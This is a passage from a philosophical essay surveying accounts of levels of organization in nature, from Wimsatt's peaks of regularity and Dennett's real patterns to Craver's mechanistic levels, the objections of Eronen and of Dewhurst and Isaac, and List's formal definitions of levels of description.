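Wimsatt (1994), in *The Ontology of Complex Systems*, extends Simon's idea from single systems to nature as a whole. He describes levels as "local maxima of regularity and predictability" among the ways that matter can be organised. If levels exist, a graph of regularity against size has peaks at some sizes and troughs between them. Eronen and Brooks (2023), in *Long descriptions for some figures in Levels of Organization in Biology*, describe an early version of this graph with seven peaks, for atoms, molecules, large molecules, single cells, smaller animals, larger animals, and societies and ecosystems. The peaks are all the same height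 in one curve and shrink toward the larger sizes in another, which Wimsatt labelled "OUR WORLD?".

Wimsatt sketched the graph without giving a unit for regularity or plotting measurements, so the evidence for the peaks has to come from examples.

Size matters because it helps determine which forces dominate. A dust grain and a bacterium have little in common, but because they are similar in size and mass, both undergo Brownian motion in water, jiggling as molecules strike them unevenly. Size alone is not enough to fix a level, however. A black hole the size of a bacterium would be far too massive for water molecules to jiggle it.

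Wimsatt therefore offers a further test. One thing is at a higher level than another if it responds to the other only as part of an average, while the other responds to it as an individual. The black hole grows according to the total mass around it, however that mass is divided into particles, but each nearby particle's path depends on that particular black hole. Unlike the part-whole ordering, this test can compare things that are not parts of one another. Wimsatt thinks passing it is probably sufficient for a difference in level, but not necessary.

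He also argues that levels are not conventional. If they were, we could choose a much tidier scheme in which any two similar things that combine form something one level up. Things at each level would have twice as many basic parts as things at the level below. An embryo follows this scheme for its first few divisions, from one cell to two, four and eight. But then cells begin to specialise, their divisions fall out of step, and some types die and are replaced while others go on dividing. Grown animals don't tend to have cell numbers near a power of two, and their working parts aren't organised by doubling either. So the scheme, though simple, picks out almost nothing that behaves in a regular way.

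This shows that facts about nature make some ways of drawing levels worse than others. A conventionalist can accept that, since a convention may be useful or useless for objective reasons. To rule out conventionalism, Wimsatt would also have to show that the good schemes agree with one another.

His own treatment of Brownian motion suggests they may not. He argues that Brownian particles fall between levels, because explanations of their motion refer either down to the molecules or up to the observer. The visible jerks come from clusters of collisions, and which collisions make up a cluster depends on the observer's eyesight and microscope. But a bacterium can be a Brownian particle, and it is also a single cell, which puts it on one of the seven peaks. Whether it is at a level seems to depend on which of its behaviours one wants to explain.

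### Detection by independent means

Wimsatt's standard for calling anything real is robustness, which he takes from the biologist Richard Levins. Something is robust if people can detect, measure, derive or produce it in several independent ways. Independent methods are unlikely to all be wrong at once. If three methods each go wrong one time in five, and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong only once in 125 times. Adding methods reduces this chance quickly even when each one is poor, though never to zero.

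Bacterial "mesosomes" failed this test. Biologists using electron microscopes took them for a new kind of structure inside the cell. Mesosomes appeared under a variety of treatments, but their size and number varied with how the sample was prepared. By the mid-1980s researchers largely knew how to produce or avoid them, and had strong evidence that they were folds in the cell membrane caused by the preparation.

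The errors have to be independent, which can be hard to check. Designers of newer IQ tests chose questions partly because the results agreed with those of older tests, so agreement between the new and old tests was weaker evidence than it seemed, even when they shared no questions.

Robustness is a good argument against someone who thinks that only elementary particles are real, because cells, people and tables are all clearly robust. Wimsatt also infers that levels are robust, because most robust things are found at levels. This inference is less secure. Many independent methods show that cells exist, but not that cells belong to a layer along with everything else of a similar size. To show that, independent methods would have to put the layer's boundaries in the same place.

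### Causal thickets

Wimsatt expects his levels to become less distinct as things become more complicated, and he attributes much of this to evolution. Animals do better when they can predict their prey and their predators can't predict them. They also pick up useful information from any source they can, including much smaller things. The human eye can respond to a single photon, and Wimsatt reports an estimate that about ten suitably arranged photons are enough to carry information. A few photons can therefore change what a whole animal does. The more such interactions there are between things of very different sizes, the less things interact mainly with others of their own size.

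Wimsatt thinks that when levels start to break down, "perspectives" often replace them. Anatomy, physiology and genetics each divide an organism into parts, and each is enough to solve some problems alone. But they can't be ranked as higher and lower levels, because it makes no sense to ask whether anatomical features are composed of physiological processes or the other way round. If too many problems require several perspectives at once, even these divisions fail and the result is a "causal thicket", in which people disagree about how to divide the system up or whether they can divide it at all. Wimsatt holds that the neurophysiological, psychological and social realms are mostly thickets, with occasional patches orderly enough to treat as levels.

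Wimsatt is a realist about levels, but his realism is strongest for atoms and molecules and weakest for minds and societies, where people argue most about reduction. He regards even the orderly parts of the psychological realm as a mixed collection that spans several levels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a more hopeful reading by James Griesemer, who thinks a thicket is how a complex system looks when scientists first encounter it, and that they then prune it into perspectives and perhaps levels. If Griesemer is right, some thickets reflect the state of research and may not last.

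### Real patterns

Daniel Dennett proposed a simpler test in *Real Patterns* (1991). One can always record an image made of black and white dots as a bit map, which lists the colour of every dot. Dennett held that the image contains a real pattern if some description of it is shorter than the bit map, whether or not anyone has found that description.

For example, suppose a picture has 900 dots in regular black and white stripes. The bit map needs 900 bits, but a short rule for drawing the stripes reproduces the picture exactly. Now suppose nine dots have the wrong colour. Ten bits are enough to give the position of any one dot, so the rule plus a list of exceptions takes only about 90 bits more than the rule alone. The stripes are still a real pattern, though an imperfect one. If each dot instead had an even chance of being wrong, knowing about the stripes would not shorten the description,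 so there would no longer be a pattern.

Leaving out the exceptions makes a description even shorter but introduces some errors. Dennett thought people do this when they predict one another's behaviour from beliefs and desires. They can choose how much error to accept, but they can't choose whether the shorter description exists.

Dennett also used the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off at each step according to the states of their neighbours. A "glider" is a group of five "on" cells that reappears one square along the diagonal after every four steps. Anyone who knows this can predict where the glider will be in 400 steps without working out the state of any cell, if nothing gets in its way. The rules apply only to cells, but the glider is a real pattern by Dennett's test.

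James Ladyman and Don Ross built a general account of existence on this idea in *Every Thing Must Go* (2007). For them, to exist is to be a real pattern, and a pattern must also support predictions about cases not yet observed. They also hold that what exists is relative to scale. There are cats at the scale of everyday life but none at the quantum scale, and there are no mountains at the scales that matter in astrophysics. They think existence is still independent of observers, because the scales and the patterns found at them are.

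Yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Ladyman and Ross among those who would dismiss or play down the notion of levels. Dennett's test doesn't require patterns to cluster at certain sizes or to be parts of one another, so one can hold that gliders, cats and economies are real without holding that they come in layers. Some philosophers would replace levels with scales. But scale doesn't track every difference between kinds of explanation. Robertson and Wilson point to Newtonian physics, which can be a useful level of explanation without belonging to any one physical scale.

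### Why there are regularities above physics

All these views assume stable regularities among large things. Fodor found such regularities baffling, since everything large consists of an enormous number of small things in constant motion. In 1997 he admitted that he didn't even know how to think about why the regularities exist, and compared the question to why the world exists.

Wimsatt had already offered part of an answer. There are vastly more possible arrangements of a thing's small parts than distinguishable states of the whole, so many arrangements must correspond to each state. The states of the whole also last much longer than any arrangement of the parts, so most small changes must leave the whole as it was. This is true even of genes, where a tiny change sometimes has large effects. Siblings usually differ at thousands of places in their genomes but still resemble their parents.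 But the argument assumes that large-scale features are stable, which is most of what puzzled Fodor.

Three chapters in Robertson and Wilson's collection take the puzzle further. Michael Strevens asks how small details can matter so much to individuals and so little to the group. Whether a particular rabbit dies today depends on exactly where it and the nearest fox happen to be. Ecologists nevertheless predict changes in the two populations with models that record no positions at all. A simple one, the Lotka-Volterra model, has x rabbits and y foxes:

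dx/dt = Rx − Pxy

dy/dt = Qxy − Sy

Here R is the rate at which rabbits breed, P how readily foxes catch them, Q how well foxes turn rabbits into young, and S the rate at which foxes die. Both populations hold steady when x = S/Q and y = R/P. If a poison kills both species at an extra rate b, R falls to R − b and S rises to S + b, so the steady number of rabbits goes up and the steady number of foxes goes down. The model therefore predicts that a poison equally deadly to both will leave rabbits a larger share of the total.

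Strevens calls a behaviour like this "semi-detached". High-level properties alone are enough to predict it roughly right nearly all the time, and those properties are also the ones that make the difference to it. He attributes this to the small details cancelling out, as they do in coin tossing. The proportion of heads typically differs from one half by about five percentage points in 100 tosses, but by only half a point in 10,000. Similarly, if each fox has some chance of dying in a given month, the death rate in a large population will stay close to that chance, whatever happens to any particular fox.

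Foxes are less uniform than coins, since old and sick ones die more often. Strevens replies that an average chance of dying will do as long as the mix of ages and states of health stays the same. If the mix changes, ecologists can count young and old foxes separately, and those counts are still high-level facts. Position is harder to handle because a rabbit's chance of dying changes from minute to minute with its distance from a fox. These differences should average out if the animals move around enough to shuffle their positions thoroughly. That is plausible for foxes and rabbits, but less so for barnacles, which spend their adult lives beside the same neighbours.

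Strevens doubts that scientists simply study the few systems where high-level models work, because ecologists apply such models wherever there are populations. When a model fails, they usually add more high-level detail, such as age groups, and this usually helps.

Of the three answers, this one gives realism the most support, because semi-detachment could have failed to occur. In the Game of Life, changing one cell can alter everything that follows. The five-cell glider travels indefinitely, but another arrangement of five cells, the R-pentomino, runs for 1,103 steps, sends off six gliders and ends up as 116 cells. Our world is more orderly, and that is a fact about the world. Modellers decide how much error to tolerate, but not whether the details cancel. However, Strevens attributes semi-detachment to behaviours and not to whole systems, so an ecosystem could be semi-detached in its total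 numbers but not in where the animals live. He also doesn't rely on any particular theory of levels.

Eleanor Knox thinks that a level of description must be both autonomous and novel. A description is autonomous if the finer facts no longer matter once the coarser ones are known. For example, someone who wants to know whether a passenger will survive a car crash can ignore the passenger's weight in grams once they know it in kilograms. But rounding the weight only removes detail, so it does not make the description novel. Novelty requires a change of variables that reveals dependencies that were not apparent in the old ones.

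She illustrates this with two equal masses m in a row, each joined to a wall by a spring of stiffness k and to each other by a spring of stiffness k′. If x₁ and x₂ are their displacements from rest and a₁ and a₂ their accelerations, then

m a₁ = −k x₁ − k′(x₁ − x₂)

m a₂ = −k x₂ − k′(x₂ − x₁)

Each mass affects the other, so neither equation can be solved alone. But adding and subtracting them gives

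m(a₁ + a₂) = −k(x₁ + x₂)

m(a₁ − a₂) = −(k + 2k′)(x₁ − x₂)

Now there are two separate and easily solved equations, one for the sum of the displacements and one for their difference. The new variables make it obvious that the compression of the middle spring depends only on the difference.

Knox doesn't count this as a new level. The new variables still depend sensitively on the exact position of each mass, and she thinks the dependencies would be truly novel only if the old and new variables were related in a more complex way. She thinks the lobster, which has three teeth in its stomach, is a better example. Ten motor neurons and one connecting neuron control the teeth with two main patterns of activity. In one pattern the teeth squeeze together, and in the other the side teeth move against the middle one to cut and grind. To explain how a lobster eats tough food, one needs to know which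 pattern is active. The exact state of each neuron hardly matters, although the relation between the neurons and the patterns is understood.

Knox is a realist about these dependencies. An investigator chooses to ask about the middle spring, but it is a fact about the springs that only the difference matters. The levels she defends are local. She thinks it makes little sense to talk about the sun "at the level of statistical mechanics", because physicists model different parts and processes of the sun with different theories. She also thinks that such levels are compatible with reduction, and that where we find them we often understand the reduction well. This answers Kim's worry that levels make sense only where reduction fails.

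Harjit Bhogal thinks that explaining regularities one at a time would not solve Fodor's puzzle. Physicists can sometimes show why very different materials must behave alike on a large scale, such as during phase changes, but they have done this for only a few cases. Separate explanations can also leave the general fact looking like a coincidence. Bhogal borrows an example from Philip Kitcher. In every year from 1623 to 1705, more boys than girls were born in London. Tracing the physical history of each birth would explain all the births but not why boys outnumbered girls every year.

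Bhogal starts instead from the fact that there are so many properties, including absurdly complicated ones, that some regularities will hold whatever the world is like. David Lewis's example was a property F that belongs to everything in the actual world and to nothing else, which makes "everything is F" a very simple regularity. The regularities that need explaining are those among *natural* properties, the ones suitable for science. Bhogal suggests that part of what makes properties natural is that they have such regularities. On Barry Loewer's version of this idea, the natural properties are those that appear in the best short summary of the facts. On Bhogal's own version, they form clusters whose members explain one another, as prices, preferences, supply and demand do in economics. With so many properties, it would be surprising if none of them formed clusters.

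This ingenious answer gives little support to realism about levels. Bhogal accepts that almost any world would have high-level regularities of this kind, so we learn little about how ours is organised from finding them. The explanatory connections between prices and demand may be objective, but Bhogal doubts that any high-level properties are special apart from their role in such connections, and a conventionalist could agree.

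### Whether the criteria pick out levels

The most common complaint about Wimsatt's account is that it has too many criteria and none of them is strict. Levels usually involve parts and wholes, and things at the same level usually have similar sizes and speeds and interact mostly with each other, but Wimsatt allows exceptions to nearly all of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, drawing on Craver, objects that almost any set of similar things could then count as a level. Wimsatt acknowledges that his criteria are loose. He counts at least five qualifiers in his own main description of levels, and thinks strict definitions would leave out most of the interesting cases.

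Robustness provides a partial reply. If several independent criteria pick out the same level, it doesn't matter much that each is imperfect. This works well for atoms, which are similar in size, have parts of the same few kinds and combine in predictable ways, but less well for organisms, which range from yeast to whales. The criteria also aren't fully independent. Parts are never larger than their wholes, and signals take longer to cross larger things, so composition, size and speed would agree to some extent even if there were no distinct levels.

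A second complaint, which is harder to answer, is that Wimsatt doesn't explain how to count or weigh the regularities at each size, as one must to find a peak. It is unclear whether only causal regularities count, or also correlations and facts about what things are made of. Bhogal's point about properties makes this worse, because if any property is allowed, there are endless regularities at every size and the graph has no peaks. Wimsatt seems to have seen part of the problem, since he wrote "(wrong choice of variables?)" above a randomly varying curve on his early graph.

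So the peaks appear only after someone has chosen the variables. Knox's springs suggest that the world can make some variables better than others, at least for a given question, and other researchers have since proposed numerical measures of which level is best. But if the best variables differ from question to question, each question could have its own graph, with peaks in different places.

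## The view that levels exist only within a mechanism

Craver and the philosopher William Bechtel hold that levels exist only inside particular mechanisms, and that every mechanism is a mechanism for doing something. They would therefore expect different questions to involve different levels. The heart's pumping has levels and so does the kidney's filtering, but nothing in nature matches the levels of one to the levels of the other. Their realism is more modest than Wimsatt's because it doesn't need peaks of regularity that run across the whole of nature.

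### Working parts

Craver uses "mechanism" for any system whose parts interact so that together they do what the whole does. Suppose a mechanism S performs an activity ψ, and one of its parts, X, performs an activity φ. Then X's φ-ing is at a lower level than S's ψ-ing if and only if it is a working part of S's ψ-ing. A working part must lie within the larger activity and contribute to it. For example, the closing of a heart valve is at a lower level than the heart's pumping because it stops blood from flowing back. The sound of the valve also comes from inside the heart, but it doesn't contribute to pumping, so it has no level relative to pumping.

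Bechtel's definition differs slightly from Craver's, which specifies only when two things are at different levels. According to *No Levels, No Problems* (Eronen, 2013), Bechtel defines a level as the set of working parts whose coordinated operations produce the phenomenon, whatever their sizes.

A part's contribution usually depends on how the parts fit together. Craver imagines someone rearranging the cells of a hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, into a bust of the Dalai Lama. The bust would weigh the same as the hippocampus, because its weight is just the sum of its cells' weights, but it could no longer process information.

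Repeating the decomposition gives further levels. X's φ-ing may itself be the activity of a smaller mechanism, whose working parts are then two levels below S's ψ-ing. At each step, Craver includes only the parts that matter to the activity at the top. If Eric plays for a championship pool team, the contraction of his arm muscles is included because it contributes to a shot that contributes to the team's victory. His hair is also part of him, but it is excluded because it has nothing to do with the victory.

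Nobody can say in advance how many levels a mechanism will have. Povich and Craver report an argument that even the lowest level differs from case to case. Working parts ordinarily need definite locations, which quantum objects often lack. The process that gives larger things definite locations happens at different points in different systems, so dividing a system into working parts may have to stop at different points too.

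### From a maze to a receptor

Craver's main example begins with a rat learning to run efficiently through a maze. One level down, the rat's hippocampus forms a map of locations and directions in the maze. Neuroscientists think forming this map is a working part of the learning because the rat uses it to find its way.

Synapses, the junctions where neurons in the hippocampus signal to one another, are at a lower level than the map. After a burst of rapid, repeated signals, a synapse can transmit more strongly for a long time, an effect called long-term potentiation (LTP). LTP is a working part of map formation because the hippocampus acquires a new map partly by changing the strength of its synapses.

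The next level down contains NMDA receptors, proteins in the membrane of the receiving neuron. A receptor lets calcium through when the sending neuron releases glutamate, which binds to the receptor, while the receiving neuron is already electrically excited. The excitation drives out the magnesium ions that otherwise block the receptor's channel. The calcium sets off chemical changes that strengthen the synapse, so the opening of the receptors is a working part of LTP. Researchers can go down another level and study how the protein changes shape as it opens.

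Each step goes from an activity to something that helps make it up. The steps have little else in common. The first goes from an animal's behaviour to the activity of a brain region, the second from that region to junctions between cells, and the third from a junction to single proteins.

Whether the receptors cause LTP depends on what "LTP" means. Craver points out that it can mean the whole process, from the burst of signals to the strengthened synapse, or only the strengthened synapse at the end. The opening of the receptors causes the strengthened synapse, but it is part of the whole process and doesn't cause that process, just as speaking the first half of a sentence is part of speaking the sentence and doesn't cause it. Craver and Bechtel conclude that nothing at one level of a mechanism causes anything at another, which matters for whether mental states can affect brain states.

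### No levels across nature

On this view, most pairs of things are not related by level. It makes no sense to ask whether a hippocampus is at a higher or lower level than the filtering units of a kidney, because neither contributes to what the other does. Povich and Craver compare stars with starfish. Both have parts within parts, but the parts are so different that there is no reason to match them up.

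Even "cells are at a lower level than organs" is false if it means cells and organs in general. A cell in the hippocampus is at a lower level than the hippocampal activities it contributes to, but not at a lower level than a kidney. If the cell contributes to one hippocampal activity but not another, it has a level relative to the first but not the second.

Synapses also have no obvious place in Oppenheim and Putnam's hierarchy of levels. A synapse includes part of one neuron, part of another and the gap between them, so it is neither a cell nor made up of whole cells. Craver thinks it is a single thing because of its role in transmitting signals.

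This account also fits the fact that levels do not correspond neatly to sciences, since the theory of spatial memory alone spans levels from memory systems to electrical currents through membranes. Povich and Craver therefore expect the sciences to form a mosaic, in which fields connect wherever they study the same mechanism and their findings constrain one another. Scientists can still reduce one phenomenon after another, in the sense of explaining an activity by its organised parts, but they need not thereby reduce one science to another.

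### Whether two things can be at the same level

Craver gives only a necessary condition for two activities to be at the same level. Both must be components of one mechanism, and neither may be a component of the other. Eronen uses the example of the retina to argue that this condition is insufficient even within a single mechanism.

Rod cells and cone cells both turn light into electrical signals, and both contain the same type of ion channel. The channels have the same size and properties and do corresponding jobs in the two cells. But the rod and the cone are different components, and Bechtel holds that there is no answer to whether parts of different components are at the same level. Eronen finds this implausible, since it is hard to think of better candidates for things at the same level.

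If the rule were loosened so that any two components were at the same level unless one was part of the other, a rod would be at the same level as both a nearby cone and every channel inside that cone, even though the cone and its channels are at different levels. Craver credits this problem to the philosopher Lindley Darden.

One could instead restrict the rule to direct components, those that aren't parts of another component. Then the outer segment of a rod, which may contain billions of light-sensitive molecules, is at the same level as a single photon or sodium ion. Eronen puts the difference in scale at a factor of at least ten million.

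Craver replies that the account doesn't need a rule for when things are at the same level. Its basic relation is being a working part of something, which determines when things are at different levels, and Craver attaches no significance to being at the same level. Similarly, one person can plainly be another's grandmother even if marriages between cousins of different ages have made it impossible to number the family's generations consistently. Eronen doubts that it makes sense to speak of levels at all if nothing can be at the same level as anything else.

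The objection is more serious when the components interact. A rod in the retina signals to the next cell by releasing glutamate, which binds to sites on that cell's receptors. The glutamate and the binding sites are subcomponents of different components, so on Bechtel's view they are in no sense at the same level. Yet one acts on the other, and Craver and Bechtel had said that causes and effects must be at the same level.

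They can keep most of this principle by rewording it. If being at different levels means that one thing is a working part of the other, the principle only needs to rule out things acting on their own parts or on wholes they belong to. Glutamate isn't part of the receptor, so its binding there doesn't violate the principle. But they do have to give up the idea that nature is divided into layers, with causes acting only within each layer.

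Eronen would drop levels and talk only about composition and scale. The two ion channels are then at the same scale, the photon and the outer segment are at very different scales, and nobody has to ask about their levels. Eronen adds that two representative reviews of research on memory and LTP never mention levels, and that neuroscientists who use the word mostly mean stages of processing, such as the retina and then the visual cortex. In *Levels of Organization*, Eronen extends this proposal to the life sciences.

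Povich and Craver answer that their account is a "distillate" of the ordinary concept, which keeps the explanatory part and drops the problems. Since both sides agree about what is part of what, much of this dispute is about the word "level". Eronen's proposal does have an advantage, because the word "component" is unlikely to make readers imagine layers running through nature.

### Whether the levels depend on the investigator

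Whether something is a working part depends on what the mechanism is supposed to be doing. Craver has argued that there are no true functions in the world, only causes and effects, and that functions reflect the perspective of whoever is explaining the system. Dewhurst and Isaac (2021), in *The Ups and Downs of Mechanism Realism*, ask whether levels built on functions can be objective. A preprint of their paper, *Mechanistic Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism*, argues that they can't if Craver is right about functions. The argument has three premises:

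1. The function of a mechanism depends on the investigator's perspective.
2. The function determines which parts and interactions belong to the mechanism, and therefore its levels.
3. Different perspectives on the same system can produce levels that conflict.

Many philosophers reject the first premise. On one common view, the heart's function is to pump because pumping helped the ancestors of today's animals survive and reproduce. A heart attack is then a malfunction regardless of anyone's interests. But two physically identical organs could also have different functions because of their histories, which is awkward for people who want to explain a mechanism by its present parts and organisation. Other philosophers ground functions in objective goals such as survival. According to the preprint, this only moves the problem, since one can ask why survival should count as a goal.

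The second premise is more secure. Someone could divide a grandfather clock into gears, chains and weights, or into left and right halves, or into metal and wooden parts. The first division is the obvious choice only if the clock is for telling the time, and someone using it as a doorstop would care about other things. Similarly, Galen thought the heart separated clean blood from waste, so he took its central wall to be a filter. William Harvey thought of the heart as a pump and identified the roles of its muscles.

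However, Galen's perspective couldn't turn the wall into a filter. An investigator's interests may determine which activity to explain without determining which parts contribute to it. The preprint accepts that levels can depend on a perspective and still be real, since the levels found from different perspectives might fit into one larger hierarchy. The argument therefore needs the third premise, which the preprint and the published paper both support with an example from neuroscience.

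Neurons usually affect one another through synapses, but they can also do so through electric fields, which neuroscientists call ephaptic coupling. Many neurons active together generate a field that can change the timing of another neuron's firing. Suppose that neuron A signals to neuron B across a synapse and also helps to generate a field E that affects B. Dewhurst and Isaac assume that things which interact are at the same level, so the synapse puts A at B's level. E also acts on B, so E is at B's level too. But A is below E, because A's activity is part of what makes up the field. A is therefore both at B's level and below it.

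They express the principle that this violates in symbols. The family of x, written Fₓ, contains everything connected to x by a chain of parts and wholes, and the peer group of x, written [x], contains everything connected to x by a chain of interactions. In a tidy hierarchy, nothing has a family member among its peers:

Fₓ ∩ [x] = ∅

Here E belongs to A's family because A is part of E, and to A's peer group because A interacts with B and B interacts with E.

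The preprint treats synaptic signalling and ephaptic coupling as two phenomena that an investigator could choose to explain. A realist about functions could reply that synapses evolved to signal and that the electric field is a side effect. The published paper blocks this reply by treating both as contributions to one phenomenon, the firing of B as part of the brain's computation. Fixing the function then still leaves more than one hierarchy, so the argument doesn't depend on functions being a matter of perspective.

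Dewhurst and Isaac contrast their example with brain surgery on an awake patient. The surgeon's brain and the patient's brain seem to be at the same level while the two people talk, but not while the surgeon is cutting. They don't count this as a conflict, because the conversation and the scalpel have different functions, since the conversation checks the patient's normal speech and the scalpel can only disrupt it.

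A realist can also question whether ephaptic coupling has a function. Dewhurst and Isaac agree that their example would fail if the coupling mattered only in disease, as in a form of facial nerve pain where damaged neurons disturb one another. They cite an experiment in which slow waves of activity spread through hippocampal tissue that researchers had cut to rule out signalling through synapses. A computer model indicated that an electric field could explain the spread. This is good evidence that fields can carry activity between neurons, but it does not show how much they do so in a healthy, intact brain.

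It is also unclear whether neurons are parts of a field. Dewhurst and Isaac write both that the neurons generate the field and that the neurons' activity constitutes it. If the field is only an effect of the neurons, A is not below E and there is no conflict.

Even if A is part of E, the example doesn't conflict with Craver's definition. A is below E because it is a working part of E, but it isn't below B, because it isn't part of B. The conflict comes from the extra assumption that interacting things share a level, which Craver can give up along with any general notion of being at the same level. Dewhurst and Isaac recognise that some of Craver's writing suggests that levels depend on composition alone. They object that such levels wouldn't distinguish mechanisms from any other collection of parts and causes. But Craver also requires each part to contribute to the activity of the whole,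 which excludes many such collections.

They also consider a weaker principle, that nothing can interact directly with its own parts or wholes, and doubt that it would avoid the problem. Yet the case of A, B and E satisfies this principle, since A is part of E but acts directly on B. The case would violate the principle only if B were also part of the field that acts on it, which the preprint suggests is possible. A realist might then try to separate B's own contribution from the rest of the field, since electric fields add together.

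So the argument is a stronger objection to neat rows of interacting parts than to working parts as such. The preprint's two authors drew different conclusions. One accepted that functions depend on perspective and gave up objective levels of mechanism, while the other decided to look again for objective functions.

### Flat mechanisms

In *Flat Mechanisms*, Fazekas argues that mechanistic explanation doesn't need things to be at different levels. On this view, a whole is a module, a stable cluster of interacting units partly cut off from its surroundings by a physical boundary or by feedback among the units. A neuron's membrane, for example, shields most of its contents, but its receptors take in signals and its endings release them. The neuron's inputs are those of its receptors and its outputs are those of its endings, so it acts at the same causal level as its parts.

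Researchers can treat the neuron as a single unit or study the units inside it. Fazekas takes these to be two descriptions with different amounts of detail, so only levels of description remain. This view makes it easy to understand how large and small things interact. It also fits the case of glutamate, because a rod signals to another cell through molecules of the two cells.

The flat view may not remove the relation Craver had in mind. Whether a neuron fires may depend on many inputs arriving together, and no single receptor determines the result. Fazekas can explain this by the organisation of the units inside the module. But those units are still parts of the neuron and contribute to its firing, which is all Craver's definition requires for them to be at a lower level.

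*Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (Craver, Glennan and Povich, 2021) redescribes mechanisms in a way that also looks flat. Its example is the roundworm *C. elegans*, which backs away when someone touches its head. The paper treats this as a process that starts with the touch and ends with the backward movement. A working part is anything causally between the two, such as the firing of a touch-sensitive neuron.

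Three kinds of experiment can identify a neuron as part of the mechanism that makes a worm back away from touch. Researchers can disable the neuron and see whether the worm still backs away when touched, stimulate the neuron without touching the worm, or touch the worm and record from the neuron. The neuron's activity has to match across the experiments. For instance, extreme stimulation can kill the neuron, but brushing the worm's head with a hair can't, so researchers learn little about the response to touch by making the neuron fire at such extreme rates.

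Under Craver's earlier test, researchers show that something is a working part by changing it to alter the whole and changing the whole to alter it. Critics objected that nobody can change a whole activity separately from its parts, so the second half of the test made no sense. The new account answers this objection by treating a touch to the worm as an intervention on the start of the process, not on the process as a whole.

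Craver and colleagues deny that this does away with levels. The whole process is still at a higher level than the firing of the neuron, because the firing is part of it. The touch and the backward movement lie outside the process, so they are neither above nor below it. But if working parts are just links in a causal chain, explaining an activity by its parts looks very much like describing its causes in more detail, which brings their view close to Fazekas's. The two sides still disagree about whether the relation between a process and its steps should be called a relation between levels, but it is hard to think of an experiment whose result would depend on the answer.

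## The view that successful levels of description reveal levels in the world

Fazekas kept levels of description but gave up levels in the world, whereas the philosopher Christian List thinks that successful levels of description are evidence that the world has levels too. *Levels of Description and Levels of Reality* (List 2022) defines a level of description as a system of concepts and categories for describing or explaining the world. This definition does not rank objects by size or sort the parts of a mechanism.

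### Four ways to define a level

Suppose someone rolls a die and reports only whether the number is odd or even. This report groups the six possible results into two sets, {1, 3, 5} and {2, 4, 6}. On List's simplest definition, a level is a partition like this one, which divides the possibilities into groups so that each possibility belongs to exactly one group. One level is higher than another if its groups can be formed by merging the other's groups. "Odd or even" is therefore a higher level than the exact number.

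"Above three or not" is also a higher level than the exact number, with the groups {4, 5, 6} and {1, 2, 3}. But neither of these two levels is higher than the other, because knowing whether the number is odd doesn't tell us whether it is above three, or vice versa. Levels are therefore only partly ordered. List expects the same of biology and geology, which both presumably depend on physics, although neither determines the facts of the other.

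Kim thought that a comprehensive scheme of levels would have to branch like a tree. List's definition allows trees and other shapes. For example, reporting both whether the number is odd and whether it is above three uses the groups {1, 3}, {5}, {2} and {4, 6}. This level lies below the two levels that report only one of those facts and above the level that reports the exact number, so branches can meet as well as divide. The definition also doesn't require a lowest level, since every level could have a finer one beneath it.

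List also defines levels as languages. A language here is a set of sentences in which every sentence has a negation and some sets of sentences are consistent and others are not. One language reduces to another by translation if each of its sentences has an equivalent in the other and the translation preserves negation and consistency. For example, "the number is odd" translates as "the number is 1, 3 or 5".

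Those two definitions concern how people describe the world. For levels of reality, List prefers to assign facts to levels, so that the physical level consists of physical facts and the economic level consists of facts about such things as inflation and exchange rates. List rejects Oppenheim and Putnam's approach of ranking entities, partly for Kim's reasons. A computer has both physical and computational properties, so it has no single level.

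A possible world at a given level specifies all the facts at that level. At the "odd or even" level, the die has two possible worlds. One level is higher than another if each lower-level world determines exactly one higher-level world, and each higher-level world has at least one lower-level world that determines it. The higher level then supervenes on the lower.

List requires every lower-level world to have a higher-level counterpart. In *Extending List's Levels*, Dewar, Fletcher and Hudetz (2019) find this too strict, because the chemical facts about Venus's atmosphere, for example, may determine no biological facts. They would also let two levels be related in more than one way, which List rules out. For instance, a political scientist might turn people's scores for options into approvals by choosing a threshold. A score of 6 counts as approval if the threshold is 5 but not if it is 7,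 and either threshold can yield every possible pattern of approval.

Coarse-graining can make a deterministic process indeterministic, as when a description of a die roll leaves out the exact motions of the hand and the die. List concludes that a process can be deterministic at one level and involve objective chance at another, and applies related ideas to free will and consciousness. Someone who thinks levels are only descriptions can accept the mathematics and reply that the chance merely reflects what the coarser description leaves out, so List needs a reason to think levels are more than descriptions.

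### From a language to its worlds

List begins with maximal consistent sets of sentences. A set is maximal consistent if it is consistent and adding any other sentence of the language would make it inconsistent. Such a set settles every question expressible in the language, and List takes it to represent a possible world at that level of description.

A language for describing rolls of a die might have only two basic sentences, "odd" and "high", where "high" means above three. It has four maximal consistent sets of sentences, or worlds, one for each combination of odd or even with high or low. The die has six results, but the language has only four worlds because no sentence in it distinguishes 1 from 3 or 4 from 6.

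List then proves that reduction, in the sense of translation, implies supervenience. Given a translation from a higher-level language into a lower-level one, he takes any lower-level world w and collects every higher-level sentence whose translation is true in w. If the die shows 5 in w, the collection includes "odd", because "1, 3 or 5" is true in w, and "high", because "4, 5 or 6" is also true.

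The collection is consistent, since all the translations are true together in w and translation preserves inconsistency. It is also complete. If a sentence ψ is not in the collection, its translation is false in w. The translation of "not ψ" is then true in w, so "not ψ" is in the collection. Each lower-level world therefore determines exactly one higher-level world. Every higher-level world is also determined by some lower-level world, because its sentences have a consistent translation and any consistent set of sentences extends to a maximal consistent one.

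The proof works, but its worlds are maximal consistent sets of sentences, and the language of astrology has such sets too. For example, "Today favours Leos" is inconsistent with its negation. This is no reason to infer that reality has an astrological level. In the earlier *Levels: Descriptive, Explanatory, and Ontological* (2019), List says that people are committed to a language's worlds if they take the language at face value. If the sentences of economics are true or false, there is a fact about which economic world is the actual one, but logic can't show that any interesting sentence of economics is true.

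Even the choice of worlds may depend on more than the language. Dewar and colleagues describe economists who assign numbers to people's welfare. Suppose Ann's welfare is 4 if she gets a holiday and 2 if she gets a coat. Many economists take this to mean only that Ann is better off with the holiday, so replacing the 4 with 100 would change nothing. Others might take it to mean that she is twice as well off. Both groups can use the same sentences, and List's construction gives them the same worlds, with a different world for each number. The first group would say that most of those worlds differ only in notation. A language can therefore determine a level only after someone has decided which differences between sentences are differences in the world.

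### Supervenience without translation

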